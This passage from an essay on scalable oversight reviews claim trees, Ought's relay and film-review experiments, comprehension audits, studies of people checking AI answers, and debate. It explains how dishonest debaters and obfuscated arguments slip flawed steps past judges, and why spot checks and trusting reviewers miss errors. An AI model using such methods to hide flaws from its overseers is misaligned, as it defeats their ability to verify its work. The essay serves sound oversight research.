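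Wentworth's examples of failure involve two people who each know half of what a task requires. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects that an owner who also knew the law would usually write a much better contract. He says he has seen the same thing in software companies, where a product designer who can code does far better than a designer and an engineer working together.

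An engineer in the same discussion gave a reason for this. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but in his experience they have to keep explaining things to each other until their understanding of the task largely overlaps. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, and a specialist who knows only lasers won't find it. He thought the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred, each working a tenth of the time.

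This argument applies less to reviewing research than to producing it. A developer doesn't need every research result to divide into checkable steps, because it can use claim trees for the results that do and send the others to experts. A step that nobody can judge in isolation does little harm if the judge recognises the problem, since the weakest-link rule then rejects the root claim. The danger is that the judge wrongly thinks the step is easy to judge. For example, the business owner can check that the lawyer's draft contains the agreed price, but may not realise that the price depends on a definition twenty pages later.

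### Whether copies of one agent would do better

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, replied that human organisations may be a poor guide. People in them have different interests, and they are expensive, so organisations have to economise on coordinators. Dai pointed out that economic theories of why firms exist, and why markets are inefficient, depend on participants wanting different things, and that most of the inefficiency in the models disappears without that assumption. Copies of one AI system might have the same goals and cost very little to run. Dai was also sceptical of the scheme, but he thought Wentworth hadn't explained why shared goals and unlimited free labour would not be enough.

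Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups where about 20 people basically wanted the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems. He thinks much of the difficulty comes from a lack of information, because it is hard to tell which part of a group's work caused a success or a failure. Another participant supported him with the example of a shared house during the pandemic. The residents had spent hours each week negotiating rules, until they agreed to pay the house a fixed charge for each unit of infection risk they took. They already trusted each other to be honest, but the charge still saved them a lot of negotiation.

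Wentworth also argued that bad ideas can spread through a tree of honest workers. Suppose someone near the bottom returns a persuasive but false argument. Each person above finds it convincing and passes it up. A large tree produces many such arguments, and the most persuasive ones reach the top, whether or not they are true.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was more hopeful because he thought developers could work out an elaborate procedure for dividing tasks once and use it in every copy of an AI system, whereas an organisation has to train each employee separately. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if so much depended on it, people should be testing such procedures on humans now.

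This dispute matters less for claim trees, because judges who give separate verdicts hardly need to coordinate. Most of the coordination is done by whoever divides the argument, who has to make each step clear to a stranger. Copies would also be poor voters, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

The relay experiment is the most direct test of what happens when people with little context share a hard task. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, proposed it as a game in 2017. The first player receives a programming problem by email and has ten minutes to write an email for the second player, and the game continues with new players until someone solves the problem. Shlegeris suggested a puzzle about cube numbers that he was 75% confident he could solve alone in five hours. He didn't know how much the ten-minute limit would slow people down. He guessed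 that simple work on an app's interface would take less than twice as long, and that translating a difficult sentence into good French might be impossible.

Before anyone had played, Shah predicted that the cube puzzle would take more than fifty times as long in a relay, or over 250 hours of work. He expected nobody to solve it unless one player could do the whole thing in a single turn. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more realistic.

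Ought ran the game from September to November 2018. *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes it as a short exploratory project to see how people divide problems when the software doesn't make them use a tree of questions and answers. Players shared a document for notes and a code editor. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both an insight and a working program. One is to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The organisers expected each problem to take one of their players, working alone, 20 to 90 minutes.

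The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours and solved four. The answer to one unsolved problem was off by only about one part in a hundred million. On another, 41 people took a turn, but a mistake in a single line of code remained at the end.

One player later recalled documents of about ten pages that gave no clear next step and sometimes took the whole ten minutes to read. This player made the most progress when earlier players had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Wentworth, who heard about the game from a participant, reports that someone would eventually ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in one turn.

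These results are weak evidence even about producing work in pieces. The 48 hours average 72 minutes per problem, and 15 of the 40 problems had chains of five people or fewer, so many problems got less time than one person might have needed. Most players had little chance to practise, and the organisers didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone. The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than people working alone.

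The relay is even weaker evidence about judging finished work. The players had to find an approach, write the code and explain their progress, and a reviewer does none of this. Checking was the easiest part of the game, because the website immediately confirmed whether an answer was right. The low success rate is therefore compatible with non-experts being able to check results they could not produce.

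The mistake that survived 41 turns is more relevant, because finding it was a checking task. None of those players had the job of examining that one line, as a judge in a claim tree would. But a judge who saw only the line might also have missed the error. The line set the starting value for a number's first digit, and whether that value is right depends on how the rest of the program uses it. The player who described the ten-page documents said that finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code. However, this evidence comes from only one bug in one program.

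### Knowledge that experts can't write out as steps

Another argument is that for many true conclusions, no suitable set of steps exists, even if people can divide work well and judge each step correctly. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90% confident of an answer much more often than they can write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that establishes the answer with that confidence and in which a layperson could verify every step.

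One reason they give is that experts use concepts that laypeople lack, and an argument can become too long to be practical without them. The other is that experts may trust a concept because it has worked in many earlier cases, rather than because they can derive it from simpler principles. Experts can describe some of those cases but may not be able to say exactly what makes the new case similar.

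Suppose a researcher who has trained hundreds of models thinks method M's reported effect on deception is too large for such a small change in training. She may be right, but to put her doubt into a claim tree, she would need a claim such as "changes of this kind rarely have effects of this size". A non-expert could look up the results she remembers but couldn't tell whether they were the right ones to compare. The same problem arises if her experience leads her to believe the result, or if an AI system has learned from its training data to recognise promising methods.

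If Barnes and Christiano are right, a rule that every accepted result must have a claim tree will reject many true results. The argument doesn't show that non-experts will misjudge the trees that people do manage to write. It is more worrying for anyone who relies on judges to reject bad results, because the best reason to doubt a result may be one that only an expert has and that appears nowhere in the tree. (Long arguments with a hidden flaw raise a further problem, which concerns finding the error rather than writing down the reasons.)

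One reply is that people can test an expert's intuition without understanding the reasoning behind it. If a researcher recorded her doubts about 50 results, and later attempts to reproduce those results confirmed most of her doubts, a non-expert has good reason to listen to her about the next one. This works best when new results resemble earlier ones and someone eventually finds out whether they were correct. Intuition without such a record deserves less trust, as the unreliable expert labels in *DeepFact* suggest.

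### Examining the people responsible

If research has to be understood as a whole, a developer could check whether anyone understands it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a student about a thesis. If those people couldn't explain the work, its development would stop.

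The audit covers what Bodkin and colleagues call a contribution, such as an experiment with its conclusions or a change in how the company trains models. A contribution may include hundreds of runs by AI agents. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it, although team members can divide the questions among themselves.

They would need different depths of understanding for different parts:

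- They need a thorough understanding of the design, of how the code behaves and of the process they followed, including why they made changes.
- For the main findings and the analysis of results, they need good familiarity and must show that they took appropriate care.
- They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field generally knows.

The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to cram. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Team members may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. The auditors ask follow-up questions and judge what the team understood when it approved the work, rather than what it has learned since.

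The possible grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. A conditional pass comes with a deadline for fixing the shortfall. After a failure, the team must pause the work and any release that depends on it until the auditors confirm the fix. After repeated failures, a unit can lose its permission to release anything and may have to withdraw earlier releases. Teams can appeal, and the company may not punish individuals for a poor result.

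Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grades with two fictional cases. In the first, a team has built a program that runs many experiments and promotes the best model. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program excludes runs that stopped early. When the auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A model from a run that stopped early could therefore be promoted because of filled-in scores. The team doesn't know whether this has happened, and it fails the audit.

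This case partly supports both sides, because expertise mattered more for choosing the claim than for judging it. The auditor needed to understand the system well to think of the question. But once someone had written down the claim that the program excludes unfinished runs, a much less experienced person could have checked it with a small test.

In the second case, an engineer runs a set of tests twice because one score in the first run is six points off. He reports only the second run without knowing what went wrong in the first, and admits that he can't justify leaving the first out. The team passes because he understands what he did and can discuss the mistake, and the auditors only recommend more careful analysis. Bodkin and colleagues intend this, since they want the grade to measure only understanding. A pass is therefore not evidence that a result is true, and a company would still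 need another way to review the result.

Audits also take a lot of skilled work. The auditors need the knowledge of subject experts, who are already in short supply. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, which would occupy two full-time auditors for about three months. They estimate 1,000 hours for the auditors and 150 for the company's staff, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit, excluding the time needed to introduce the auditors to the company and give them access.

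Because each audit would take so many resources, a company could audit only a sample of its work. If a fraction f of contributions would fail an audit and auditors choose n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 10%, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding one. This may be enough to discover that a company is losing track of its own research, but it would leave most results unexamined.

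Bodkin and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that people are paying less attention. They studied code changes in public AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Fewer comments may mean less careful reading, but the figures don't measure what the reviewers understood.

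Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no practical experience with the audits and that the grading standards are immature. In the pilot, a failed audit wouldn't force anyone to stop work. Auditors would grade each team independently before comparing notes, with a target of agreeing on at least 90% of the ratings. The pilot could therefore measure cost and consistency. But if the auditors found no gaps, Bodkin and colleagues say, they couldn't tell whether the researchers understood their work or the audit had missed gaps in their understanding.

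## Can a non-expert judge a single step? Ought's experiments and later tests

For most of 2019, Ought tested whether people could judge one step of an argument without seeing the rest. Participants evaluated claims about a text they could not read. The texts were music and film reviews rather than research, but the procedure was very close to the one a claim tree requires.

### A game with an honest and a malicious expert

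In the game that Ought described in October 2019, a judge had to say what a reviewer for the music website Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, or roughly a hundred words, and so never saw the whole review. Two experts had read the full review, and each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible but wrong answer. The judge could trust the quoted words because neither expert could invent a quotation or misstate its position in the review.

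The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge had to work out which answer was honest. That judge could also ask questions, which went to further judges, until someone chose an answer without asking anything.

Anyone can understand an album review, so Ought created a gap in knowledge between judge and expert by withholding the text from the judge. Rohin Shah explained in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, that Ought wanted a set-up in which the judge picks the honest answer no matter how capable the malicious expert is. Because human players may not think of the best tricks, Ought gave the malicious expert advantages that the honest one lacked.

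After several months, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably find the honest answer. It had expected players to discover good ways of questioning the experts as they played more rounds and got feedback. They found some, but many worked only for album reviews or under the game's particular rules. One strategy was to split each answer into separate claims and ask for evidence on each. Another was to ask the experts which procedure the judge should use, and then follow it. A third was to have the experts write out a complete argument for each answer in a standard format before anyone judged it, which is close to what Ought tried next.

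Ought concluded that developing good strategies takes concentrated work by a few people, and that a background in probability and logic helps. This is less of a problem for claim checking, because a reviewer can follow a procedure that someone else has worked out. But the finding suggests that untrained people won't develop a good procedure by themselves, and Shah took it as a reason to train the people who oversee AI systems.

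Another problem was that judges sometimes carelessly misread a question or a passage, and one such mistake could let the malicious expert win. The games also became very long. In the game that ran for over two months without an answer, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions. Shah thought the experiments were still too exploratory to support big conclusions.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

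For its next experiment, published in January 2020, Ought dropped the open-ended questioning and had experts write the whole argument in advance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The same expert then built a claim tree to support the claim, even if it was false. A different expert added rebuttals, which were quotations from the review that might undermine a step.

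Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim, so they had to guess. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the argument had subclaims. Some judges rated a subclaim, while others rated the inference from the subclaims to the root claim. Judges gave a probability and a written explanation each time.

The analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. Of the judgments, 1,552 concerned depth-2 trees, which averaged about four steps. Ought therefore used about 32 judgments to evaluate each claim about a one-page review.

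Several people judged each step, and Ought used two settings to turn their probabilities into a pass or a fail. The first was a percentile, which determined how much weight the sceptical judges got. If four judges gave 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile would be 17.5% and the 50th (the median) would be 25%. The second was a threshold that the value at the chosen percentile had to exceed. Ought then combined the steps by the weakest-link rule.

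In the results below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that judges accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

| Version of the tree | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0, best settings | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1, best settings | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
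| Depth 2, best settings | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Depth 2 | 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Depth 2 | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Depth 2 | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

At its best settings, the depth-2 procedure accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Those results would satisfy a reviewer who cares most about avoiding false acceptances.

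### Why the best figures flatter the method

Ought chose these settings after seeing the judgments. For each depth, it looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%, then reported how well they did on the same trees. Some settings will look good on any small set of data by luck. At depth 0, for example, the judges had no evidence, and their median probability was 50% for both true and false claims. The search still found settings with perfect precision, because the procedure accepted only two claims at those settings and both happened to be true.

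Other settings gave much worse results. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, which someone might well have picked in advance, accuracy was 0.59 and about a third of the false claims passed. With the median and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim.

The sample is also small. Even if Ought had fixed the settings beforehand, 10 true claims out of 11 accepted would be compatible with a long-run precision from about 59% to nearly 100%. Precision also depends on the share of submitted claims that are true, which was about half for Ought. If only one in ten were true and the judges accepted true and false claims at the same rates as they did at the best settings, precision would fall from 91% to about 54%.

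The published figures contain two small inconsistencies. Ought says it analysed 49 trees, but its counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51. It also reports nine false acceptances and twelve false rejections for the 25th-percentile setting. Those numbers would give a precision of 0.57, but the published precision is 0.60, which fits eight false acceptances. Neither inconsistency is large enough to change the overall result.

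Most steps had only a handful of judgments, so the 1st percentile was almost the same as the lowest one. Under the best settings, a single judge could in effect veto a tree by giving one of its steps a probability below about 23%. Using the lowest judgment worked better than using a typical one because the judges were too trusting. They disagreed widely about the same steps, but on most steps their average was above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. When a step was obviously bad, one or two people tended to notice and the rest did not. A veto also becomes stricter as more people judge a step, and Ought had not held that number constant.

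Judges did better at depth 1 than at depth 0, but this shows only that people judge a claim better when they have seen evidence for and against it. Any benefit from splitting the argument would appear as a difference between depths 1 and 2. Accuracy was 0.65 at depth 1 and 0.69 at depth 2, and Ought acknowledges that its results don't establish a difference. Some depth-2 judges had also seen more text than the depth-1 judges.

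### What the judges overlooked

Ought examined the nine trees in which it counted a false acceptance to find the causes. In eight trees, judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing, and in eight, individual steps were too complex. Seven trees had both problems.

One of these trees was about a film banned in China. The root claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had reached a worldwide audience despite the ban. It had four subclaims:

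- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

A judge who reads these subclaims quickly will probably accept the root claim, since they mention the politics, the ban and the excitement. But none of them connects the excitement to the politics. The reviewer instead wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert who wrote the rebuttals couldn't point out the missing connection, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review states that a subclaim is missing.

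A careful reader who knew nothing about film could have found this flaw by checking which subclaim supported each part of the root claim. An argument about method M would have the same flaw if its root claim covered deception in general but its five subclaims, though true, covered only one set of test prompts. A non-expert could learn to ask for evidence about other situations, and a checklist might help. Ought proposed better instructions, more practice and smaller steps, but had not tried any of them.

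Another tree failed in a way that no judge could have prevented. The root claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which suggests teenagers but referred to immature people in their twenties. The evidence of their age was spread across the review, in details such as one character's college degree, and was hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal. In the general pattern Ought describes, a claim is more than 60% likely to be true given only the quotation, but less than 10% likely given the whole review. A judge who sees only the quotation can therefore be correct to answer "probably true" and still help to pass a false claim.

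This supports the critics who argue that people have to understand research as a whole, though not conclusively. The second expert had read the review and knew what was wrong. If the rules had allowed rebuttals in the form of claims, that expert could have written "one of the activists has finished college" and attached the quotation. Ought wanted to try allowing such rebuttals next. The procedure would then depend less on the judges and more on an honest opponent who understands the whole text.

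Three of the nine root claims may not have been false, so the judges perhaps did a little better than the figures show. Most of the twelve false rejections were not the judges' fault either. In eight, mistakes by the expert who wrote the tree, such as vague claims or overly specific subclaims, contributed substantially. In six, the evidence was too indirect for a small tree. One review, for example, described at length the indifference and hostility that a character called Ruth meets every day. The paragraph as a whole gave a favourable impression of the film, but no single sentence praised it, so there was little to quote.

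Ought also listed several weaknesses in the design. Its own employees wrote the trees, knew the purpose of the experiment and were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. Many participants judged more than one step of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and discarded judgments from people who said it had affected them.

### How Ought's experiments ended

Ought had hoped to move on to deeper trees and then to whole collections of books. It later wrote that it had instead ended the experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters. Evans (2020) announced the film-review results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented there that the results did not seem very conclusive, and asked what had happened to the further experiments and what this implied for factored cognition.

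Ought gave a partial answer in August 2022, when someone asked whether anyone was still researching the idea. Ought said the research was continuing inside Elicit and named interested researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind. Its example was the question of whether a study was double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the researchers knew who received the treatment. Elicit might break this question into smaller tasks, such as deciding whether a given paragraph mentions a placebo. The answer to that task would be a confidence level and the relevant phrases.

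In this version a language model judges the step. The change made sense for a product, but it did not show whether people can judge the step. Ought (2023) then transferred most of its staff to Elicit, sold it the intellectual property, and expected to do very little for the next few years.

### Guided checking of an AI system's answers

More recent experiments have used real AI output and harder subjects. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave each of 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. The participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

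Half of the participants also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written and ranked by priority. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. GPT-4 had chosen the version with the word *klaku*, and its list began with the exact meanings of *klaku* and *krixa*, the word in the other version. These items are much like leaf claims, because a person who knows no Lojban can check them in a dictionary. Everyone then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

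People with the list got 73% of the questions right, and people without it got 74%. Both groups would have done slightly better by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. Another ten people, who did the research without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73%. Two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main study, but ten people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people trusted the final answer more whenever they could confirm any part of it. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, so a diligent person will find plenty to confirm.

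Claim trees might reduce this problem. Under the weakest-link rule, a tree with one bad step fails even if its other four leaf claims are true, and a judge who sees only the bad step doesn't know whether the others are correct. Recchia and colleagues' participants, by contrast, read the whole answer and gave one overall verdict. But splitting up the work would not remove the bias entirely. The judges of a research result would know that each claim came from a capable AI system, and Recchia and colleagues expect this to influence people before they start checking. Ought's judges leaned toward believing claims even though half of the root claims were false.

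In the first wave of participants, people with a list of suggested questions did slightly worse than those without one (72% against 74%). This difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert, so the study is evidence against mediocre guidance rather than against guidance in general. Recchia and colleagues also had software break GPT-4's answers into single facts and check each one by web search, but this didn't improve on asking a model the question.

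An earlier experiment in the same paper gives some support for using rebuttals. In it, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an older model, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. Participants were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Reading both arguments made no difference overall, but participants who had read them were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so the result needs confirmation.

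### Specialists who check single claims

*DeepFact* describes an experiment with people who should be much better judges, PhD students who had published in their own fields, such as control theory, public health and environmental engineering. The students wrote research questions, AI systems answered them with long reports, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. They then judged whether single sentences agreed with the scientific literature.

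The researchers knew the correct labels for 143 of the 621 sentences in the test set. They had created 120 of these by making real sentences false, for example by reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualification or crediting a finding to the wrong source. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

Working alone, the students labelled 87 of the 143 sentences correctly, or 60.8%. Because 120 of the sentences were planted errors, marking every sentence as unsupported would have scored 84%. Even if the students rejected all 23 true sentences, they must also have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors, more than a quarter. When the researchers later revealed the planted errors and explained how they had made them, the students agreed with 99.3% of the labels, so they could recognise errors they had not found themselves.

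The students did better when they reviewed labels from AI agents. In the first round, an agent labeled each sentence and gave its reasons, and the students decided whether to change their own labels. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%. They corrected 32 of the 40 mistakes where the agent was right, and gave up only four of the 23 correct labels that it disputed. But they corrected none of the 16 sentences that both they and the agent had labeled wrongly. After two more rounds with stronger agents, accuracy reached 90.9%. The students reviewed the same sentences each time, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again rather than from the agents.

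If specialists miss more than a quarter of planted errors in their own field, non-experts are unlikely to do well at the same task. However, the students had to find the evidence themselves, which could take hours for a difficult sentence, whereas a leaf claim in a good tree comes with its evidence attached. The low score matters most for claims about other people's research, such as that no earlier method has achieved a certain result, because no single file can settle such claims.

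A pilot for the study also casts doubt on whether several judges will correct one another. When the researchers added a second person with a slightly different speciality, that person often deferred to the first, or both settled on the same superficial judgment. Agreement rose without any gain in accuracy. Ought's judges worked separately, so they could not defer to each other, but they could still share a superficial reading, as they seem to have done with the film banned in China.

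### From reviews and fact questions to machine-learning results

Leaf claims are probably harder to judge in film reviews than in research, while inference steps are probably easier. A judge of a review has to interpret irony and figurative language from a short quotation. A judge who compares the processor hours in two training logs doesn't have to do this, and can open the whole file if something is unclear. Ought's error rates therefore probably overstate how often judges would get this kind of check wrong.

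Inference steps are harder for non-experts to judge. Ought's judges accepted conclusions that went beyond the subclaims, even though they understood every word of the arguments and all the facts about each root claim were on a single page. In machine learning, a judge may also have to know what other explanations are possible, such as a grader that marks evasive answers as honest. The trees would also be longer, so each mistake would do more damage. The questions about law and surgery are more like machine learning research in that participants lacked background knowledge as well as information. But each of those questions had a correct answer that an expert could confirm, while a research result may be partly right or hold only under certain conditions.

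A more direct experiment would give non-experts real machine-learning results, some with planted flaws, and compare checking single steps with reviewing the whole paper. The organisers could start with results that other researchers have reproduced, together with their code and logs, and would plant one flaw in each of half the results. Some flaws should make a leaf claim false, such as test prompts in the training data. Others should leave the leaf claims true but undermine the conclusion, for example by tuning the baseline less carefully than the new method. People or AI systems unaware of the flaws would write the claim trees. One group of non-experts would then judge single steps, while a control group with similar training would read whole papers, with the same total working time for each result. A few experts should also review whole papers, to show how many of the flaws anyone could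 be expected to find.

Ought's list of its own mistakes is a good guide to the details. The organisers should set the percentile, the threshold and the number of judges per step before they collect any data. They should recruit enough people that nobody sees two steps of the same tree. Someone other than the tree's writer should choose the root claim. Rebuttals should be claims with their own evidence, not just quotations.

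The experiment would have to be several times larger than Ought's, which had 25 false root claims. Suppose whole-paper review accepts 30% of flawed results and stepwise checking accepts 15%. Each group would then need about 120 flawed results to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, or fewer if both groups reviewed the same results. The organisers would also need a similar set of sound results to make sure that stepwise checking doesn't do well merely by rejecting nearly everything.

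## Can a flawed step be found in a long argument?

Ought's film-review trees averaged about four steps, so judges could look at every step several times. An argument for a research result may have hundreds of steps, and reviewers then have to check either a sample or all of them. Each choice goes wrong in a way that can be predicted with simple arithmetic.

### Spot checks and error rates

Suppose that one of an argument's n steps is flawed. A reviewer picks m steps at random, and a judge who looks at the flawed step notices the flaw with probability c. The chance of catching it is

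c × m/n.

With 200 steps, 20 checks and c = 0.8, the chance of catching the flaw is 8%. The reviewer would have to check 125 steps to catch it half the time, and even checking all 200 would catch it only 80% of the time.

Under the weakest-link rule, where an argument fails if any step is rejected, checking every step also causes false rejections. Even if judges wrongly reject only 1% of sound steps, a sound argument of 200 steps passes with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

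Having several judges check each step can prevent many of these errors. With three judges and a majority vote, the chance of rejecting a sound step falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the sound argument passes about 94% of the time. The chance of catching the flaw rises from 80% to about 90%. Checking a single result then takes 600 judgments.

These figures assume that the judges err independently. But a catch rate of 80% could also mean that every judge notices the same four out of every five flaws, in which case adding judges would not raise the catch rate.

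The number of flaws matters too. If 20 of the 200 steps were flawed, the same 20 spot checks would catch at least one about 82% of the time. A long argument is therefore fairly easy to check if it would take many errors to overturn it, and hard to check if one error is enough. Several of the proposals below depend on this difference.

### An opponent who points to the weak step

In debate, an opponent chooses which step the judge looks at. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. A second AI system objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing its calculation, and the second objects to one line of the trace, which calls a library (a collection of ready-made code). The first cites the library's documentation,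 and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up the version number.

If every claim rests on two subclaims, an opponent can get from the main claim to any one of 256 leaf claims in eight choices. The judge then checks only that leaf claim, so the judge's error rate applies once rather than 256 times. At the rates above, a flawed argument would fail about 80% of the time, but only if an honest opponent knows where the flaw is. A sound argument would survive about 99% of the time, though this figure is optimistic because a dishonest opponent will steer the judge toward whichever step the judge is most likely to get wrong.

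Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) and supported it with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They showed that a judge with little time can settle any question in a class called PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is working out which player can force a win in certain board games on very large boards. There are too many lines of play to list, but the judge only has to follow the one that the debaters choose.

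The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano hoped that real AI systems would come close enough, because they might have learned efficient ways of representing hard problems. They later decided this was too optimistic. If the debaters' computing power is limited, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify within that limit. In many such cases, the debaters could just as well write out the whole argument and have a program trained to imitate a human judge check every step.

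### Rules that came out of human debates

Barnes and Christiano reached this view after testing debate with people on physics questions. They hired judges online and at first got careless verdicts. They then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges would be attentive but not experts.

Dishonest debaters won some free-form debates by avoiding precise answers and steering the discussion away from their weak points. The researchers therefore divided the debate into rounds. Each side states a set of claims and may object to the other's claims, and the next round is about one disputed claim. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

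This let a dishonest debater make several true claims that together suggested something false, so the honest debater had no single claim to attack. The researchers added to every round the question of which answer is better given everything both sides have claimed. The honest debater could then choose this question for the next round and argue that the claims don't support the conclusion. The inference step in a claim tree has the same role.

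Debaters also used vague wording and decided later what they had meant. The remedy was cross-examination. With AI debaters, the organisers save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question the copy later. The copy doesn't know where the debate went next, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

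The researchers also had to change the scoring. Suppose the honest debater says a claim is 98% likely to be true and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the verdict goes to whoever put the higher probability on what turns out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The researchers instead used a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes, so debaters do best on average by stating their real probabilities.

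Julian Michael and colleagues tested debate on reading comprehension in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges answered hard questions about stories they had not read. Human debaters who had read the stories argued for opposite answers and showed the judges short quotations. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the correct answer in half the cases. The honest debater could search the story for the passage that settled the question, so the test doesn't show what happens when neither side can find the flaw.

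The benefit may also depend on who judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes 200 debates in which one AI system defended a true statement and another a false one, with three turns each. Debate helped people but not weaker AI models. A developer who uses a small model as the judge to save money may therefore lose that benefit.

### The obfuscated argument problem

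The new rules didn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither can say which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the two primes.

Suppose the debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs the quick test and gives a two-step proof that the test is reliable. The steps are that a certain mathematical statement is true, and that the test always works if that statement is true. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above X. At least one of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which.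 Anyone who could reliably tell, for this split and every later one, could find the factors.

The honest debater can only reply that one of the two claims is wrong, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the two steps of the honest proof. If the debate continues, both arguments lead to some small claim that one side calls correct and the other calls only probably correct. When the judge checks such a claim, it is always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one. The judge could tell the two arguments apart only by checking enough claims to find the rare false one, and the arithmetic of spot checks shows how many that takes.

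Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in a short proof would be much easier to find than the factors of a huge number, so failing to find one is informative. They were more worried by the physics debates, which covered icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, among other things. For every physics question they studied, they thought a dishonest debater could produce an argument that nobody could distinguish from an honest one. In their examples, it was unclear even at the first branches which half contained the mistake, and the only easy way to find it was to read every step.

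Honest arguments were long too, so a judge can't distrust an argument just for its length. Two honest arguments for the physics questions had around 30 steps each when less than half of the tree was written out, and a mistake in any of many steps could have undermined them. The honest side could often win at the bottom of the tree only if the judge was at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect. Asking whether the argument is the real reason for the debater's belief doesn't help either, because an honest expert's real reason may be an intuition.

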